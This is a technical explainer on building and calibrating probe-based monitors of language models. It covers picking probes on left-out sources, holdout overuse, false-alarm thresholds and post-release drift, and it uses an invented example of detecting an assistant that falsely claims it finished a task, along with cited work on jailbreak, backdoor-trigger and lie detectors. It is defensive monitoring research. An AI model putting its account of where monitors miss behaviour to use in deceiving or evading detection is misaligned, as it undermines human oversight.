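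The candidates should include a difference in means and logistic regression with a wide range of penalties. The difference in means is a stable comparison and can show that a fitted probe's penalty is too weak. Whitening is worth adding if the developer suspects a strong nuisance, and CARE is worth adding if the examples have context labels. All of these take little compute to fit once the activations are available.

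The direct evidence for choosing the penalty on left-out sources is weak, although this seems like the obvious next step. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a similar idea on image classifiers with 64 possible settings. The standard rule picked the setting with the best accuracy on held-back examples from all the training sources. The alternative took the 16 best settings by that measure and chose among them by accuracy on left-out sources, with a penalty for uneven results. Across 14 test domains in two new datasets, the alternative raised accuracy by an average of 0.097 percentage points (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960) but lowered it in nine domains.

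Zaveri suggests that the available sources may not differ from each other in the way they differ from the next one. Each trial model also trains on fewer sources than the final model. Neural networks for images differ greatly from linear probes, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for probes, but it suggests using left-out scores mainly to reject tools that fail badly. In hindsight, the alternative rule did worst when it chose a setting far down the standard ranking, losing in all six such cases compared with three of the other eight.

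### An invented example with three tools and four sources

Suppose a company wants to detect when its assistant falsely tells users that it has finished a task. The company has labelled conversations from four sources, covering refunds, travel, computer support and coding. The table gives each tool's AUROC on familiar data, then on each source when the company leaves that source out of training. All the numbers here are invented.

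| Tool | Familiar data | Refunds | Travel | Support | Coding | Average of left-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression, light penalty | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

If the company tested only on familiar data, it would choose the lightly penalized probe, which has the lowest average on new sources. If it compared only that probe with the difference in means, it would find that their ranking reverses on new sources, and it would deploy the difference in means, the cruder tool. The strongly penalized probe is better than both on new sources, so the company should deploy it.

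Most of its advantage over the lightly penalized probe comes from coding. On the other three sources, the two average 0.88 and 0.85, a difference that might not show up in small test sets. If most new traffic resembled coding, the difference in means would do about as well as the strongly penalized probe.

The company should then retrain the chosen probe on all four sources with the same λ. In software that takes C instead, keeping λ the same means lowering C, because there are now more examples.

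### Overusing the left-out sources

Left-out sources give an unbiased test only while they don't influence the design. A developer who checks the scores, changes the probe and checks again gradually fits the probe to those sources. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes how this happens when researchers reuse held-back data to choose features or decide when to stop training.

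In theory, scores can become much less accurate when developers use them to design later tools. If a developer fixes k tools in advance and scores them on n examples, the errors in the scores are at most on the order of √(log k / n). If each tool can depend on the scores of earlier ones, the errors can reach the order of √(k/n), according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). For 100 tools and 1,000 examples, these expressions are about 0.07 and 0.32.

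Reusing test sets has done less harm in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) recounts that when researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, accuracy generally fell, but the models that had done better on the old tests also did better on the new ones. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a study of machine learning competitions that found no significant overfitting from reuse. It also cites evidence that having many classes protects a test set from such overfitting, but a monitor usually has only two classes.

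These findings are less reassuring about whole sources, because the new image test sets imitated the way researchers had made the old ones. A monitor developer may have thousands of examples but only four sources. Suppose 20 tools are equally good, and each tool's AUROC on a source varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average over four sources then has a standard deviation of 0.025, and the best of the 20 averages will typically be about 0.047 too high. With three tools, the excess would be about 0.021.

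The safest remedy is to set aside one more source and test only the final choice on it. Zaveri did this with whole datasets, fixing the selection rule before looking at the last two. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) notes that on a benchmark of colored digits, most of the gains from specialized methods vanish when researchers can't use the test environment to choose settings. The drawback is that the developer can't use the reserved source for training or selection. If the monitor fails on it and the developer makes changes, the next version needs another new source.

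Where new sources are hard to find, the developer can at least limit the number of comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) limits each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain when researchers use that domain for selection.

### Set the alarm threshold on realistic traffic

A monitor that ranks inputs well can still have a poorly set threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For a logistic regression probe on four language models, they used 200 curated instructions to set a threshold that should wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts. At that threshold, the probe flagged between 12% and 26% of harmless prompts from real users. The curated instructions came from a dataset that also supplied some of the probe's training examples, and they scored lower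 than real users' prompts.

Resetting the threshold using real users' prompts reduced false alarms to 3–5%. But the average share of jailbreaks caught fell from 77–95% to 40–71%, so the original detection rates had depended on a threshold that produced more false alarms.

Thresholds for fitted probes failed even more badly in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026). Xie, Wang and colleagues wanted to stop models from working on unanswerable math problems, such as ones with missing information, without interrupting answerable ones. They trained logistic regression probes on grade-school word problems, where the AUROC on held-back reasoning was at least 0.989. They also tried a simple rule that counts phrases such as "missing information" and divides the count by the length of the reasoning so far.

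The researchers checked each tool every 250 tokens and set its threshold to interrupt 5% of answerable grade-school problems. The table gives the range across four language models. A false alarm is an interruption of an answerable problem.

| Tool | False alarms, elementary problems | False alarms, harder problems | Unanswerable harder problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3–7% | 31–44% | 87–98% |
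| Single-component direction | 0–14% | 2–21% | 69–98% |
| Uncertainty phrases | 3–9% | 1–6% | 73–86% |

The single-component direction comes from partial least squares, a method that finds the direction most strongly related to the label. With two classes and one component, this is the difference between the class means, apart from any rescaling of the entries. On harder problems, its false alarm rate rose less than that of logistic regression but still reached about four times the target. On two of the models, the rate was already above 10% on elementary problems. Xie and colleagues used this direction only to diagnose the probe's failure, and they caution against treating it as a good alternative.

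Simplicity alone doesn't explain the phrase rule's success. Another simple rule, stopping the model after a fixed length, interrupted 21% of answerable problems on one of the harder sets and 13% on the other, averaged over 12 models. Harder problems take longer to solve, so the normal length increases with difficulty. The phrase rule also involved some fitting, since the researchers used a classifier trained on grade-school problems to find candidate phrases, then kept only those that clearly expressed uncertainty.

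AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it can stay high despite these failures. Suppose harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms. If every score rises by 1 on new data, the AUROC stays at 0.983, but false alarms rise to 26%. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes this pattern in a detector for hidden triggers planted in language models. The detector's signal remained useful across several types of input, but the right threshold changed.

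Resetting the threshold solves that problem, but AUROC can be misleading even on a single dataset. If every attack scored higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94, but the monitor would catch none of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and all of them at 7%. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar case in another detector, which had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of attacks. It caught 11% of them at a 5.4% false alarm rate and all of them at 7.6%.

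Some thresholds do transfer to new data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one was lying. With a threshold set on familiar data, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. But a developer can't assume that a threshold will transfer, or rely on software defaults. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets left out of training and found that the best overall threshold was 0.01 instead of the usual 0.5.

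The company in the invented example should therefore set its threshold on a recent sample of real conversations, after people have checked the highest-scoring ones for deception. If a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest conversations flags 6% of them, a service with 50,000 conversations a day gets about 3,000 false alarms instead of 500. The sample also has to be large, because with 1,000 honest conversations only ten score above a 1% threshold, and the true rate of false alarms could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

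### Watch for disagreement after release

Labels are scarce once a monitor is in use, but the developer can still compare tools without them. A difference in means and a fitted probe can use the same activations, so running both adds very little computation. If they disagreed on 2% of conversations before release and now disagree on 9%, the traffic has probably changed in a way that affects at least one of them. People can label some of the disputed conversations to find out which, and the developer can add those examples to the training data.

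*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) supports a more elaborate version of this check, which trains a second classifier to match the deployed one on familiar data but disagree with it as much as possible on new, unlabelled data. If the second classifier disagrees much more often than it would on familiar data, the test flags the change in the data as harmful. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) improves how the second classifier learns to disagree, and its method detected changes more reliably in heart disease records.

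Such a test can raise false alarms. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) gives an example in which the data change but the deployed classifier still gets every case right. The second classifier can still fit the familiar data while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the new data. A rise in disagreement is therefore a reason to label more conversations, but it doesn't prove that the monitor has failed.

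Agreement between two probes is even less conclusive, because both can depend on the same misleading feature. Both recipes seem to have done this on the false denials that Moustafa and colleagues tested. A different kind of tool, such as the prompted model that Kramár and colleagues paired with their Gemini probes, is less likely to make the same mistake. The developer can also label a random sample of conversations that no tool flagged, but this works poorly for rare behavior. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing none.
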